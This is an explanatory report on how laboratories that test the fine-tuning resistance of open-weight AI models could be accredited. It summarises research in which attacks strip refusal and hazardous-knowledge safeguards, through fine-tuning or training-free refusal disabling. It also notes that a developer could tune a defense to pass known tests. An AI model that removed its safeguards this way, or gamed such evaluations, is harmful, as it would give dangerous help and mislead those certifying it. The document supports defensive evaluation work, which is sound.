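# Accrediting the competence of organizations that test fine-tuning resistance

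## Fine-tuning resistance and the bodies that would vouch for it

Fine-tuning resistance is the degree to which the safeguards in a downloadable AI model survive attempts to train them away within a stated budget. The natural way to check a claim of resistance is to have a testing laboratory attack the model and report the results. A successful attack proves that the safeguards are weak, but a failed attack proves much less, because the laboratory may lack the skill to break them.

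A laboratory's failure to find a working attack is stronger evidence of fine-tuning resistance if the laboratory is good at finding attacks. Suppose a reader initially thinks there is a 50% chance that some attack within the budget would work. If the laboratory finds such an attack nine times in ten when one exists, its failure should lower the reader's estimate to about 9%. If it finds one only one time in five, the same failure should lower the estimate only to about 44%, which is hardly worth paying for. The reader therefore needs to know how good the laboratory is at finding attacks, which its report can't establish. In many other kinds of testing, knowledge of a laboratory's competence comes from accreditation, in which an outside body examines the laboratory itself.

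### Why anyone can retrain a released model

A language model's behavior depends on billions of numbers called weights, or parameters. During training, a computer feeds the model examples, measures how far its output is from the desired output, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error, with each adjustment counted as one step. Fine-tuning continues this process on a finished model, using a much smaller set of new examples.

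An open-weight model is one whose trained weights anyone can download, run and retrain. *Secure Third Party Access to Frontier AI* (2026), from the British defence think tank RUSI, contrasts it with a closed model, which users can reach only through a chat product or another interface that the developer controls.

Developers train most models to refuse dangerous requests, and some also try to remove hazardous knowledge so that the model can't help much even if it complies. Both are safeguards, meaning properties built into the model to stop it from giving dangerous help. Developers of closed models also add filters that check inputs and outputs. But a filter is a separate program, and *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) points out that anyone who holds the weights can leave it out. Lasting protection for an open-weight model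 therefore has to be in the weights, which fine-tuning changes.

A fine-tuning attack is further training done to remove a safeguard. To undo refusal, for instance, an attacker trains the model on dangerous requests paired with helpful answers until it complies. The attacker doesn't need the developer's permission. Casper and colleagues report that leading methods for resisting these attacks have repeatedly failed within dozens of training steps, and that the best have lasted only several hundred when tested by outsiders. The developer also can't recall an open-weight model after releasing it. When outside evaluators found that an April 2025 update of GPT-4o, a closed model, flattered users excessively, OpenAI restored the previous version. It can't do that with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading more than three million times a month.

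According to the same paper, any model's safeguards can be removed with enough data and enough steps, so the useful question is how much removal costs. A safeguard's least removal cost, C, is the smallest amount for which any attacker could remove it. Nobody can observe C directly. An attack that succeeds for $200 shows that C is at most $200, but an attack that fails after $200 shows only that this attack doesn't work at that price. Another attack might work for $50. Certifying a safeguard for a budget B means claiming that C is greater than B, so that no attack costing B or less would remove the safeguard, including attacks nobody has thought of yet. The error to worry about is a false pass, which is a verdict that the safeguard survives the budget when an attack within the budget would remove it.

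### What a certificate would have to state

If every safeguard can be removed with enough resources, no model can truthfully be certified simply as "resistant to fine-tuning." Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, suggest residential safes as a precedent. A TL-15 rating certifies that a safe withstands an expert with a limited set of common burglary tools for 15 minutes. The rating doesn't cover longer attacks or other tools.

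A certificate for a model would need the same kind of limits: a threat, a budget, a behavior to measure and a threshold. Take an invented case. A developer has tried to remove dangerous biological knowledge from a model and plans to release the weights. It wants a certificate that reads:

> An attacker who fine-tunes this model on publicly available text, spending at most $5,000 on computing across all attempts, will not raise its score on the WMDP biosecurity questions above 35% while keeping at least 90% of its general ability.

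WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, is a set of multiple-choice questions that test expert knowledge closely related to hazardous knowledge. Guessing gives a score of 25%. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2025) reports that Llama-3-8B, an open-weight model from Meta, scored 70.5% on the biosecurity part with no protection added. A ceiling of 35% would limit the attacker's score to less than a quarter of the way from guessing to the unprotected model's score.

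The developer's certificate covers only fine-tuning on public text, so it could be true of a model that is still unsafe. Attackers can also remove parts of a network, merge it with another model or interfere with its internal activity while it runs. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* argues that resistance to fine-tuning is an incomplete notion of tamper resistance, because people who run a model on their own machines can often manipulate its prompts or internal representations with far fewer resources.

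The budget is hard to specify. Tamirisa and colleagues define their attacker by computing power, giving 500 steps of fine-tuning as an example, and exclude anyone willing to spend a large fraction of what it cost to train the model (such a person could train an unprotected model instead). But the number of steps is a poor guide to effort. Casper and colleagues note that even thousands of steps may take minutes and cost tens of dollars. The budget also depends on whether it includes the search for the best attack settings. Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *TAMPERBENCH*, tried 40 combinations of training settings for each pairing of model and attack and kept the most damaging. Counting the whole search instead of only the most damaging run could change the budget by a factor of about forty, so the invented certificate's budget covers "all attempts together".

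The choice of which behavior to test matters because a test can miss what a model still knows. Qi and colleagues describe a model that can no longer pick the right letter in a multiple-choice question but can still explain the answer in prose. A quiz is unsuitable when the safeguard is refusal. Hossain and colleagues used StrongREJECT, which scores replies to harmful requests from 0 to 1 according to whether the model complied and how specific and convincing the reply was.

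The threshold needs a companion figure for general ability, since a ruined model is no use to an attacker. Hossain and colleagues counted an attack only if the model lost no more than a tenth of its score on a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. When they dropped that condition, the most "harmful" version of Qwen3-8B had fallen from 59% to 18% on the broad test. A developer can also exploit the lack of such a figure by submitting a model that is already ruined. Tamirisa and colleagues observe that overwriting a model with noise would make it highly tamper-resistant but worthless. The certificate should therefore record the model's general ability before any attack.

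### Testing, certification and accreditation

The standard vocabulary, ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), gives each term one meaning, although people speak loosely of "certified laboratories" and "accredited products". The invented developer's path to its certificate shows how the terms relate.

When a developer states that its own product meets a requirement, the ISO/IEC standard calls this a declaration. Work by outside consultants still counts as the developer's own if they act on its behalf and under its control. RUSI's definition of a third-party evaluation requires only that the evaluator be a separate organization from the developer. The ISO/IEC definition also requires the evaluator to be independent of the product's provider and to have no interest in the product as a user. Plenty of commissioned red-teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses) could meet RUSI's definition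 but not the ISO/IEC one.

The developer next sends the model to a testing laboratory. Testing means determining one or more characteristics of a thing according to a procedure. The laboratory runs its attacks and reports, say, that the highest WMDP score it reached within a $5,000 budget was 31%. The report records these findings and may include an opinion on whether the model meets the requirement, but it does not automatically lead to a certificate.

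A certification body reads the report, considers whether the work was adequate, and decides whether the evidence shows that the model meets the stated requirement. If so, it issues the certificate. Certification is this third-party statement about the product, and under the standard it "does not, of itself, provide contractual or other legal guarantees". The body can withdraw the certificate later, for example if someone finds an attack that takes fewer resources. When a certificate is withdrawn for a safe or a medical device, the maker can also recall the product, but copies of an open-weight model remain with the people who downloaded them.

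The accreditation body examines the laboratory or the certification body, not the model, and attests to "its competence, impartiality and consistent operation" in specific activities. An accredited laboratory has shown an examiner that it can do certain tests properly, but its accreditation is not a judgment of any product it tests.

Those "specific activities" make up the scope of accreditation, the list of tests that an accreditation body has found a laboratory competent to perform. A typical example is the *Schedule of Accreditation* (2025) for the accounting firm KPMG, issued by UKAS, the United Kingdom's national accreditation body. It lists the kind of product (security of IT products and systems), the type of test, the document that governs the test and the location where KPMG may perform it. Accreditation for one line of such a table does not extend to any other. If the developer's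 laboratory were accredited for testing firewalls, it could accurately call itself accredited, but that would not be evidence of its skill at fine-tuning attacks.

The European Union already runs a chain like this for IT product security, under a scheme called EUCC. *Accreditation of ITSEFs and CBs for the EUCC Scheme* (Blot, 2024) lays out its rules. The testing laboratories, called Information Technology Security Evaluation Facilities (ITSEFs), must operate independently of the certification bodies. Laboratories need accreditation under ISO/IEC 17025, and certification bodies under ISO/IEC 17065. Accreditation alone isn't enough for certificates at the assurance level "high", which covers the most demanding evaluations. For these, both must also get a separate authorisation confirming that they meet further requirements on technical competence.

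### Able, impartial, and trying hard

A certification body deciding whether to believe the 31% report has to find out three separate things about the laboratory: whether it is competent, whether it is impartial, and whether it tried hard on this job.

A laboratory's ability depends on its people, methods and equipment. A competent laboratory knows the published attacks, can tune them to an unfamiliar model and can devise new ones. Qi and colleagues insist on this last skill because a claim of robustness should be tested with attacks built against the particular defense. An examiner can test a laboratory's ability in advance by giving it a model with a known weakness and seeing whether it finds the weakness.

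Impartiality, in the ISO/IEC vocabulary, is objectivity about the outcome. It differs from independence, which is freedom from someone else's control. A laboratory that no developer owns is independent, but it may still lean towards a pass because it hopes for another contract. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) complains that safety claims about AI systems still rest entirely on companies' own evaluations or on vendors that the companies select. Assessing a laboratory's impartiality requires evidence about its ownership, its fees and who chose it, which technical examination cannot provide.

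Effort does not follow from the other two, but it is easy to overlook because it seems to. If an attack succeeds on one run in five, depending on the random order of the training examples, a laboratory that runs it once will miss the weakness 80% of the time. The same laboratory, with the same staff and code, will miss it about 11% of the time if it makes ten independent runs. This is close to what happened when Qi and colleagues repeated published attacks with new random seeds and broke two safeguards that had withstood them. A laboratory on a fixed fee saves money by stopping early, even if it has no preference about the verdict.

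The ISO/IEC definition of accreditation explicitly covers competence and impartiality, but not effort on a single job. The closest term is "consistent operation", which may be enough where a written procedure fixes the number of runs. But the search for a new attack on a new safeguard has no natural end, so somebody has to decide when to stop. A competent laboratory may know how much searching is enough and still do less, because it has more reason to work hard during its accreditation assessment than on a routine job months later. To judge effort on a particular job, the certification body would need a record of the attacks tried, the number of runs of each, and the hours and computing spent.

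### Whether such an accreditation exists

As of early December 2026, no scope of accreditation for fine-tuning resistance has come to light. New programs for AI testers cover other subjects. AI Verify Foundation's *AI Tester Accreditation Programme*, in Singapore, is for firms that test generative AI applications. Accreditation from the cybersecurity body CREST covers whole systems, including prompts, data sources and tools, but *CREST launches AI testing standard for cyber firms* (Tarre, 2026) does not mention retraining weights. *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management* (Singal, 2026) describes schemes from the British standards body BSI for biometrics, language-model performance and product risk management. The directory of a national accreditation body such as UKAS could still contain a narrow scope that has gone unnoticed.

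The gap is not surprising, because an accreditation scope lists tests and Hossain and colleagues found no standard approach to testing tamper resistance. EnterpriseSG's *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts* describes Singapore's proposal for an international standard, ISO/IEC 42119-8, on benchmarking and red-teaming generative AI. The standard may or may not cover fine-tuning attacks.

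There may also be little to certify yet. Hossain and colleagues attacked 21 open-weight models, and for every model at least one attack raised the StrongREJECT score above 0.74 while leaving general ability largely intact. This suggests that a competent laboratory would mostly report failures. Accreditation matters mainly when a model passes, because anyone with the weights and the attack settings can check a failure by repeating the attack.

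## Attack strength and the problem of the false pass

A laboratory's attack strength is how close its attacks come to the best ones possible. Nobody can measure it directly on a model whose weaknesses are unknown.

### When a pass is false

C* is a model's least removal cost across all possible attackers, and C_L is the least removal cost for a particular laboratory, L. Because L is one of the possible attackers, C_L is at least C*. If L could not succeed at any cost, C_L is infinite.

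A pass at budget B means that C_L is above B. It is false if C* is at or below B, so a false pass happens exactly when

> C* ≤ B < C_L

The ratio C*/C_L is a convenient measure of attack strength. It equals 1 for a laboratory that matches the best possible attacker and falls towards 0 as the laboratory's attacks get weaker.

Suppose the best attacker could remove a model's safeguard for $1,200, while a strong laboratory would need $3,000 and a weak one $9,000. The ratio of the best attacker's cost to the laboratory's is then 0.4 for the strong laboratory and about 0.13 for the weak one. With a budget of $5,000, the strong laboratory breaks the model and the weak one falsely passes it. With $2,000, both falsely pass it, since the best attacker needs only $1,200. With $1,000, both pass it correctly, so a correct pass is not evidence that a laboratory is competent.

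The certification body knows much less than this example assumes. If the laboratory gives up after spending $5,000, the body learns only that C_L is above $5,000.

The essay *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit* calculates removal cost as the cost per training step times the number of steps. It estimates that 10,000 steps of fine-tuning cost about $200 in one study of small models, so $5,000 would pay for 25 attacks of that length. Larger models cost more per step, but a laboratory with $5,000 to spend on a small model is more likely to fail because it lacks the right attack than because it runs out of money.

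### Why repeating a failed attack adds little

Suppose again that the reader initially sees a 50% chance that some attack within the budget would work, and that the laboratory has one method, A. A works on 40% of breakable models, meaning those that some attack within the budget would break, and each run on that 40% succeeds half the time. A never works on the other 60%. The chance that n runs of A all fail on a breakable model is then 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5ⁿ.

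| Attacks that failed | Chance of this result if the model is breakable | Reader's estimate that the model is breakable |
|---|---|---|
| 1 run of A | 80.0% | 44.4% |
| 5 runs of A | 61.3% | 38.0% |
| 10 runs of A | 60.0% | 37.5% |
| 5 runs of A and 5 of a different method, B | 37.5% | 27.3% |

The first few repeats help because they rule out bad luck. After that the estimate hardly changes, and even a thousand runs of A would leave it at 37.5%, because repeating A can't show whether A suits this model. Giving half of the ten runs to method B helps much more. The last row assumes that B is as good as A and that its failures are unrelated to A's. If B is only a variation on A, the two will tend to fail on the same models and the gain will be smaller.

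### Budget, number of attacks and coverage

A laboratory can have a large budget and weak attacks. The budget B in the certificate's claim limits what the attacker may spend. The laboratory may need to spend more than that, because it has to search for an attack that a well-informed attacker already knows. Suppose a laboratory has 40 combinations of settings to search, as Hossain and colleagues did in TamperBench. If each try costs $200 and only one combination works, an attacker who has read about that combination pays $200. A laboratory that stops at $5,000 has tried 25 combinations and has a 15 in 40 chance of having missed the one that works. Trying all 40 would cost $8,000. So a laboratory testing a $5,000 claim should be free to spend more than $5,000 on the search, provided that the attack it finds costs less than $5,000 to carry out.

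The number of attacks tried is also a poor measure of their strength. In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) tested an attack that requires no training and has 96 variants on the model they studied. They counted a harmful prompt as answered if any of the variants tried drew a harmful reply. On a model protected by SEAM, a defense meant to make harmful fine-tuning ruin the model, twenty variants picked at random got answers to 39% of the prompts in the BeaverTails collection, while a single variant selected beforehand for its results on practice prompts got answers to 58%. All 96 variants got answers to 73%.

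Running one well-chosen attack variant is not always enough. On another set of prompts, HarmBench, the single selected variant scored only 8% against the SEAM model, while the best five scored 90%. Against a model protected by TAR, an older defense, the selected variant scored 6% on BeaverTails, compared with 19% for twenty random ones. A laboratory that relies on a single attack will therefore sometimes badly overestimate a model's resistance.

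Coverage is the range of attack types that a laboratory tries. A laboratory could excel at fine-tuning attacks and never try any other type. If a certificate covers only fine-tuning, the C* that determines whether it is true is the lowest cost among fine-tuning attacks, which may be far higher than the lowest cost among all attacks.

### TAR, from thousands of steps to hundreds

TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance) is the best-documented case of a verdict that changed with the tester. The method repeatedly simulates a short fine-tuning attack on the model, measures how well the attack worked, and adjusts the original weights so that such attacks achieve less. In an early version of their paper, from 2024, Tamirisa and colleagues wrote that attackers could not remove the resulting safeguards "even after thousands of steps of fine-tuning". They had tried 28 "adversaries" (attack configurations,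 not separate people or teams), with attacks of up to 5,000 steps.

Qi and colleagues then repeated three of those attacks with the original code, running each five times and changing only the random seed. In the original tests, two attacks had left the model's score on the WMDP biosecurity questions near the guessing level, and the third had raised it to about 45%. In the repeats, the best run of each attack raised the score above 60%, close to that of the model without TAR. Each attack took 1,000 steps, well within the claimed 5,000, so the earlier verdict was a false pass by the definition above.

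The original figures fell within the range of the five repeats, so there is no reason to think anyone misreported them. Tamirisa and colleagues happened to get some runs in which the attack did badly. The first few repeats tend to catch this kind of error.

More repeats would not have helped with RepNoise, the other defense that Qi and colleagues examined. Its original test code had no randomness and always presented the training examples in the same order, so every run would have given the same result. When they shuffled the examples, the worst of five runs produced a model that was, in some settings, almost as harmful as the one without the defense.

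The team also made the attacks stronger. They replaced the original custom training code with a widely used program, which made the attacks more reliable. They then worked out why TAR had stopped some of the attacks and designed a new one to get around that obstacle. It worked consistently and needed no more steps than the originals. The team also recovered most of the biosecurity score by training on text that TAR was supposed to leave the model able to use. That text should not have contained the removed knowledge, so the knowledge had probably stayed in the weights.

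The count of 28 adversaries made the first evaluation look broader than it was. According to Qi and colleagues, 20 of the 28 used the same fine-tuning approach on the same dataset with different settings. Two used a common kind of fine-tuning that needs less compute, and both largely broke the safeguard even in the original tests. But the main result was an average over all 28, so these two successes had little effect on it. An average is the wrong summary because a real attacker would use whichever attack works.

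By the time the TAR paper appeared at a conference in 2025, Tamirisa and colleagues had reduced the claim from thousands of steps to "hundreds of steps" and the number of adversaries to 26. They thank five of the people who carried out the re-evaluation for useful discussions but don't say whether those discussions prompted the change. The new set of attacks was probably also stronger, since two rival safeguards averaged 65.8% and 66.0% after attack, up from 60.1% and 57.2% in the early version.

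The published paper gives the result for every adversary, so it shows how much the choice of attack matters. After attack, the TAR model averaged 35.2% on the biosecurity questions, about half the score of the model with no defense. Eighteen of the 26 adversaries left it at 30% or below, and the other eight raised it to between 43% and 68%. Under the 35% ceiling from the invented certificate, and assuming the attacked models kept enough general ability for the attacks to count, a laboratory that picked one of these adversaries at random would pass the model 69% of the time. If it picked five, it would pass the model 13% of the time, and if it ran all 26, it would fail the model. Tamirisa and colleagues acknowledge that the method's robustness varies between kinds of attack, and think later work could fix this.

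The verdict on TAR also depends on whether the tester checks the model's remaining general ability. In the first version of their re-evaluation, Qi and colleagues found that TAR had cut the model's score on a school mathematics benchmark from 74.4% to 4.8%. Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026) account for this loss in *TamperTest*. They test a model every 100 steps during an attack, multiply its error rate on the WMDP questions by its score for general ability, and add up the results over the attack. TAR ranked last of eleven models, behind several with no special defense.

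The model scored 0.917 out of 1 on safety alone, meaning it got only about 8% of the hazardous questions right. Guessing would get 25%, so the model probably often failed to give a usable answer. Its average for general ability was only 0.144.

### How general the gap is

Casper and colleagues found a pattern similar to TAR's across the literature. Papers on defenses often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of harmful training examples, while the best defenses have lasted several hundred steps in outside tests.

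The comparison is less stark than it looks because examples and steps are different units. Each step usually processes a batch of examples, so 300 steps with a batch size of 32 would process 9,600 examples. Some of the claims may therefore be closer to the outside tests than they appear. Hossain and colleagues cite the comparison but give both figures in steps, which makes the gap look larger than the original wording supports. The TAR figures don't have this problem, since both versions of the claim were in steps.

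A gap like this can arise without dishonesty. A team that has built a defense knows which attacks it trained against and will naturally test with similar ones. It may also stop testing once the results are good, whereas outsiders trying to break the defense tend to continue until they succeed. Publication incentives could also make defenses look weaker than they are, since a failed attempt to break one makes a less interesting paper.

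### TamperBench and how far verdicts move

Hossain and colleagues attacked every model in the same way to keep the tester's luck from affecting the comparison. Their 21 models came from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families and had between 0.6 and 8 billion parameters. Five were versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct to which other research teams had already applied defenses. Of the nine threats, two fine-tune the model on harmless data, as an ordinary user might, and can weaken the safeguards by accident. Six fine-tune it with harmful intent. The last disturbs the model's internal activity while it runs, without changing the weights.

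For each pairing, an automated search looked for the settings that produced the highest StrongREJECT score within the limit on lost general ability. With that much searching, nearly all the attacks worked. The undefended models with 7 to 8 billion parameters reached worst-case scores of 0.86 to 0.90. The six malicious fine-tuning attacks averaged between 0.76 and 0.84 across the models, so a laboratory that knew only one of them would still have broken most models. The most effective attack scored highest on only 14 of the 21 models.

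The defended models did little better. A model defended with CRL had a worst-case score of 0.87, compared with 0.88 without the defense. TAR lowered the worst-case score to 0.76, but even before any attack, the model defended with it scored 0.18 on a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, compared with about 0.45 for the undefended model. Hossain and colleagues also applied seven defenses themselves to each of three models, producing another 21 models to attack. Four of the seven defenses changed the average score after malicious attacks by no more than 0.04 on two of the three models.

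The clearest evidence that attack strength matters comes from an experiment in which researchers deliberately weakened one of their own attacks. They applied a defense called Booster to Qwen3-8B and tuned its settings to resist the weak attack. This lowered the score after that attack from 0.56 to 0.07, which would look like near-total resistance. After the full-strength attack, every defended model in the experiment scored at least 0.82. Two laboratories could therefore receive the same model, run the same kind of attack in good faith, and report opposite results. The effect was smaller elsewhere; on Llama-3-8B, for example, the same tuning only reduced the weak attack's score from 0.56 to 0.41.

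This experiment also points to a risk in publishing test methods. Booster looked so good on Qwen3-8B because Hossain and colleagues had tuned it against the same attack they then used to measure it. A developer who knew exactly which attacks a laboratory would run could do the same, deliberately or not.

Verdicts also depended on the scoring method. StrongREJECT scores can come from a general-purpose language model that applies written criteria, or from a smaller model trained to reproduce those scores. Under the written criteria, Llama-3-8B-Instruct averaged 0.85 after malicious attacks, with or without the CRL defense. The smaller scorer gave 0.70 with CRL and 0.76 without. It also gave TAR 0.41, which a laboratory with no other scorer might reasonably take for a real success. Hossain and colleagues trained their own version of TAR, and it scored 0.79 under the written criteria, compared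 with 0.85 for the undefended model.

The TamperBench experiments tested only safeguards that work by refusal, so they provide little evidence about models from which developers have removed dangerous knowledge. Larger models received only a preliminary check, in which one fine-tuning attack, tried in 30 combinations, raised the score of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model to 0.93. Size alone therefore doesn't seem to protect a model.

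### Attacks that need no training

All the defenses described so far are meant to stop an attacker from removing the safeguard by training the model. Kuo and colleagues asked whether an attacker needs to train the model at all. They used two known techniques, one that disables the mechanism behind refusal and one that manipulates how the model's reply begins. The first was much more effective on the largest model they tested, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The table shows the percentage of harmful prompts in three sets that drew a harmful reply before and after that attack.

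| Defense | BeaverTails | AdvBench | HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond ordinary refusal training | 13 → 85 | 5 → 97 | 7 → 97 |
| SEAM | 2 → 73 | 0 → 96 | 1 → 93 |
| TAR | 5 → 26 | 4 → 62 | 29 → 33 |

SEAM made the model look safer than the ordinary one before the attack but left it nearly as exposed afterwards. TAR held up better, but it is unclear by how much. In the same paper's separate analysis of how many variants an attacker needs, TAR's figures after the full attack are 68% on AdvBench and 77% on HarmBench. Kuo and colleagues trained these TAR and SEAM models themselves, so the results may not apply exactly to the versions the original teams released.

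*Jailbreaking Open-Weight LLM Defenses Without Fine-tuning* (2026) describes the same two attacks on the same three collections, with success rates rising from under 10% to between 16% and 97%. It appears to be a shorter account of the same work, so it shouldn't count as independent confirmation. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* adds different models. One of its three, SafeLM-1.7B-Instruct, was protected during its original training, not afterwards, and another, a small Llama model, had a self-destructive safeguard. The paper reports "substantial increases in harmful response rates" under attacks on the models' prompts and internal representations.

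None of this contradicts Tamirisa and colleagues' claim for TAR, which they explicitly limited to fine-tuning attacks. But someone who wants a dangerous answer doesn't care which kind of attack produces it, so for that person C* is the cost of the cheapest attack of any kind. On the SEAM model, the cheapest attack involves no training.

How well these attacks work should depend on what the safeguard does. Kuo and colleagues argue that they succeed because the model still holds the harmful knowledge and has only learned not to share it. Such an attack would recover little from a model that lacked the knowledge, so the developer in the invented example, who tried to remove biological knowledge, might have less to fear than a developer who relied on refusal. But TAR's biosecurity score came back after training on unrelated text, so a laboratory would have to check that the knowledge was really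 gone.

Kuo and colleagues also tried adding the refusal-disabling attack to the defense's training as a remedy. This lowered the success rates of their attacks by 10% to 20%, but many remained high. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* recommends testing a model against manipulation of its prompts, internal representations and weights before release. A laboratory whose scope is limited to fine-tuning would cover only part of that list, however strong its attacks were.

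## What accreditation under ISO/IEC 17025 establishes

ISO/IEC 17025 is the international standard for laboratories that test products or calibrate instruments. It lists what a laboratory needs to produce results that others can rely on. It does not prescribe particular tests or set pass marks, because it covers work as different as measuring lead in paint and looking for security holes in routers. The current edition (ISO, 2017) applies to laboratories of any size.

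### How an assessment runs

*National Voluntary Laboratory Accreditation Program (NVLAP) Procedures and General Requirements* (Leaman and Hackett, 2020) describes how NVLAP, an accreditation body within the US standards institute NIST, accredits laboratories. The laboratory applies for a particular scope and sends in its organization chart, management documents and the records of its latest management review. An assessor whose experience matches the scope reads these documents and may require changes before visiting.

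The visit normally takes one to five days. Assessors work through a checklist so that every laboratory gets a comparable examination. They may inspect equipment and records, interview staff and watch demonstrations of tests. At the end they present a written report of any nonconformities, meaning requirements the laboratory doesn't meet. The laboratory has 30 days to explain the cause of each nonconformity and prove that it has fixed the problem, or to submit a plan if the fix will take longer. NVLAP grants a first accreditation only when the laboratory has resolved every nonconformity. It visits again during the first year and every two years after that, and it can make unannounced visits.

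This timetable would be awkward for a fine-tuning laboratory. In five days an assessor could watch the staff run a published attack on a model that others have already broken, but a search for a new attack on an unfamiliar safeguard could take weeks. Two years between visits is also a long time in a field where TAR's claimed resistance fell from thousands of fine-tuning steps to hundreds between 2024 and 2025.

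NVLAP also sets up an accreditation program only in response to legislation or a request, and the requester has to identify the test methods and estimate how many laboratories would apply. Hossain and colleagues found no standard approach to testing tamper resistance, so the requester would have to choose methods first.

### What the requirements would mean for a fine-tuning laboratory

NATA, the Australian accreditation body, summarizes the standard clause by clause in its *ISO/IEC 17025:2017 Gap analysis* (2018). The laboratory must keep identifying risks to its impartiality, including those from its staff's relationships, and show how it removes or reduces them. For a laboratory that tests fine-tuning resistance, the hope of another contract would be one of these risks. The standard doesn't forbid developers from paying for their own tests or require the laboratory to be a separate company.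 Leaman and Hackett include manufacturers' in-house laboratories among those that can apply to NVLAP, so an AI developer could in principle obtain accreditation for its own red team. A reader who wants an outside tester still has to check who owns the laboratory.

The laboratory must write down what competence each job requires and authorize people to develop methods, validate them, analyze results and release reports. A laboratory that tests fine-tuning resistance should require more competence of people who design new attacks than of those who run published ones. But the laboratory sets these requirements itself, and only an assessor who knows the field would notice if they were too low.

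Equipment includes machines, software and reference data, and the laboratory has to verify that it works before using it. The training program probably deserves more attention than the computers. When Qi and colleagues replaced custom training code with a widely used program, their attacks became more reliable, so a laboratory with faulty code could unknowingly pass a weak model. Running the same code on a model with no special protection would expose the worst faults, because the attack ought to succeed on that model.

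The laboratory must also monitor the validity of its results between assessments. The methods NATA lists include repeat tests, retests of stored items, comparisons within the laboratory and blind samples. For a blind sample, a manager could put a model with a known weakness among the clients' models and see whether the staff find the weakness. The standard also calls for comparison with other laboratories where possible, including through proficiency tests.

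The laboratory's technical records for each test must contain enough information for someone to repeat the work under nearly the same conditions. For a failed fine-tuning attack, this would mean recording the exact weights, training data, settings and random seed of every run. The laboratory doesn't have to put all of this in its report, so a certification body that wants to judge the laboratory's effort should ask for the records separately.

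The laboratory must state in its report that the results relate only to the item tested, and it must identify opinions as opinions. "None of our 240 runs raised the score above 31%" is a result, while "No attack costing $5,000 or less would raise it above 35%" is an opinion. The laboratory must document the basis for an opinion and have an authorized person release it. The invented developer's certificate states an opinion of this kind, which goes beyond what the laboratory found.

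If the customer wants a pass or fail verdict, the laboratory and customer must also agree beforehand on a decision rule, which specifies how the results determine the verdict. The laboratory must consider the risk of a wrong verdict when it chooses the rule. In tests of fine-tuning resistance, the rule should state how much unsuccessful searching is enough for a pass.

### Fixed and flexible scopes

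Leaman and Hackett require a scope of accreditation for tests to identify the products tested, the methods used and the tests performed. A laboratory with a fixed scope normally needs a fresh evaluation before it can report a new or changed test as accredited, as INAB's *Flexible scope of accreditation for ISO 17025 and ISO 15189 testing* explains for Ireland. A laboratory that tests fine-tuning resistance under a fixed scope could spend much of its time running old attacks or waiting for approval to add new ones.

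A flexible scope lets the laboratory add or change methods within agreed limits without asking the accreditation body first. *EA Requirements for the Accreditation of Flexible Scopes* (2023), from European Accreditation, the association of Europe's national accreditation bodies, allows this only if the laboratory has shown that it has a sound process for designing and validating new activities. The laboratory must keep an up-to-date list of what it does under the scope and normally provide it on request. Swedac, Sweden's accreditation body, examines the changes afterwards, according to its *Accreditation with flexible scope*.

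An entry for the laboratory in the invented example might look like this in each form:

| | Fixed scope | Flexible scope |
|---|---|---|
| Products | Open-weight language models of up to 10 billion parameters, with safeguards that remove biological knowledge | The same |
| Test | Highest WMDP biosecurity score reached by fine-tuning on public text within a stated budget, with at least 90% of general ability kept | The same |
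| Method | Laboratory method FT-01, version 3: six named attacks, 40 combinations of settings for each, five runs of the most damaging combination | Fine-tuning attacks that the laboratory selects, adapts or develops, and validates under its procedure FT-00; current list on request |
| Not covered | Attacks that don't fine-tune the model | The same |

A flexible scope suits the work better, but an accreditation body might not grant one at first. European Accreditation warns that the competence needed for new and emerging activities may not yet be fully known, and tells accreditation bodies to consider this before agreeing to flexibility. UKAS may start a new applicant on a fixed scope and review several examples of how the applicant introduces changes before extending the scope (UKAS, 2019).

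UKAS doesn't allow a laboratory to use this flexibility to introduce a new technique if it has never shown competence in the key components. A new way of fine-tuning around a defense would probably fall within the flexible entry above. The attack that Kuo and colleagues used to disable refusal without any training would fall outside it, so the laboratory would have to apply for an extension.

A flexible scope isn't a mark of higher quality, and European Accreditation forbids laboratories and accreditation bodies from implying that it is. The laboratory still has to validate each new activity before issuing an accredited report, which could delay a job if the staff invent an attack halfway through. The delay matters little if the new attack works, because anyone can confirm the result by repeating it. But if the attack fails, the reader needs to know whether it would have worked on other models,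 which the laboratory can establish only through validation.

### Validating a method that finds nothing

European Accreditation's *40.5 Question on Validation / Verification of methods* explains that a laboratory has to validate methods it has developed itself, and standard methods it modifies or uses outside their intended scope. For an unmodified standard method, it only has to verify that it can achieve the expected performance. Good fine-tuning attackers adapt their attacks to each defense, so a good laboratory would often have to validate its methods.

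*Method validation*, from the International Atomic Energy Agency, lists the usual techniques for validating a method: testing it on reference materials, comparing its results with those of another validated method or another laboratory, studying the factors that influence the results, and assessing the uncertainty. Laboratories that test fine-tuning resistance can already study the factors, much as Hossain and colleagues did when they deliberately weakened an attack. The first two techniques are harder because they require something trustworthy to compare with.

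If a method is meant to find a working attack whenever one exists, the natural way to validate it is to run it on models that someone else has already broken within the budget. If it breaks 18 of 20 such models, its estimated success rate is 90%, but with so few models the 95% confidence interval runs from 68% to 99%. If the method then fails on a new model, the reader from the earlier examples, who starts with a 50% chance that the model is breakable, should lower that to between about 1% and about 24%, depending on where in the interval the true rate lies.

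Even this range assumes that the new model is like the 20 used for validation. A chemist who finds no pesticide on an apple can report that any residue is below the method's limit of detection, which the chemist has established by adding known amounts of the pesticide to clean apples. This works because the pesticide behaves much the same way on every apple. But a model with a new kind of safeguard may behave unlike any model in the validation set, and the confidence interval doesn't account for that.

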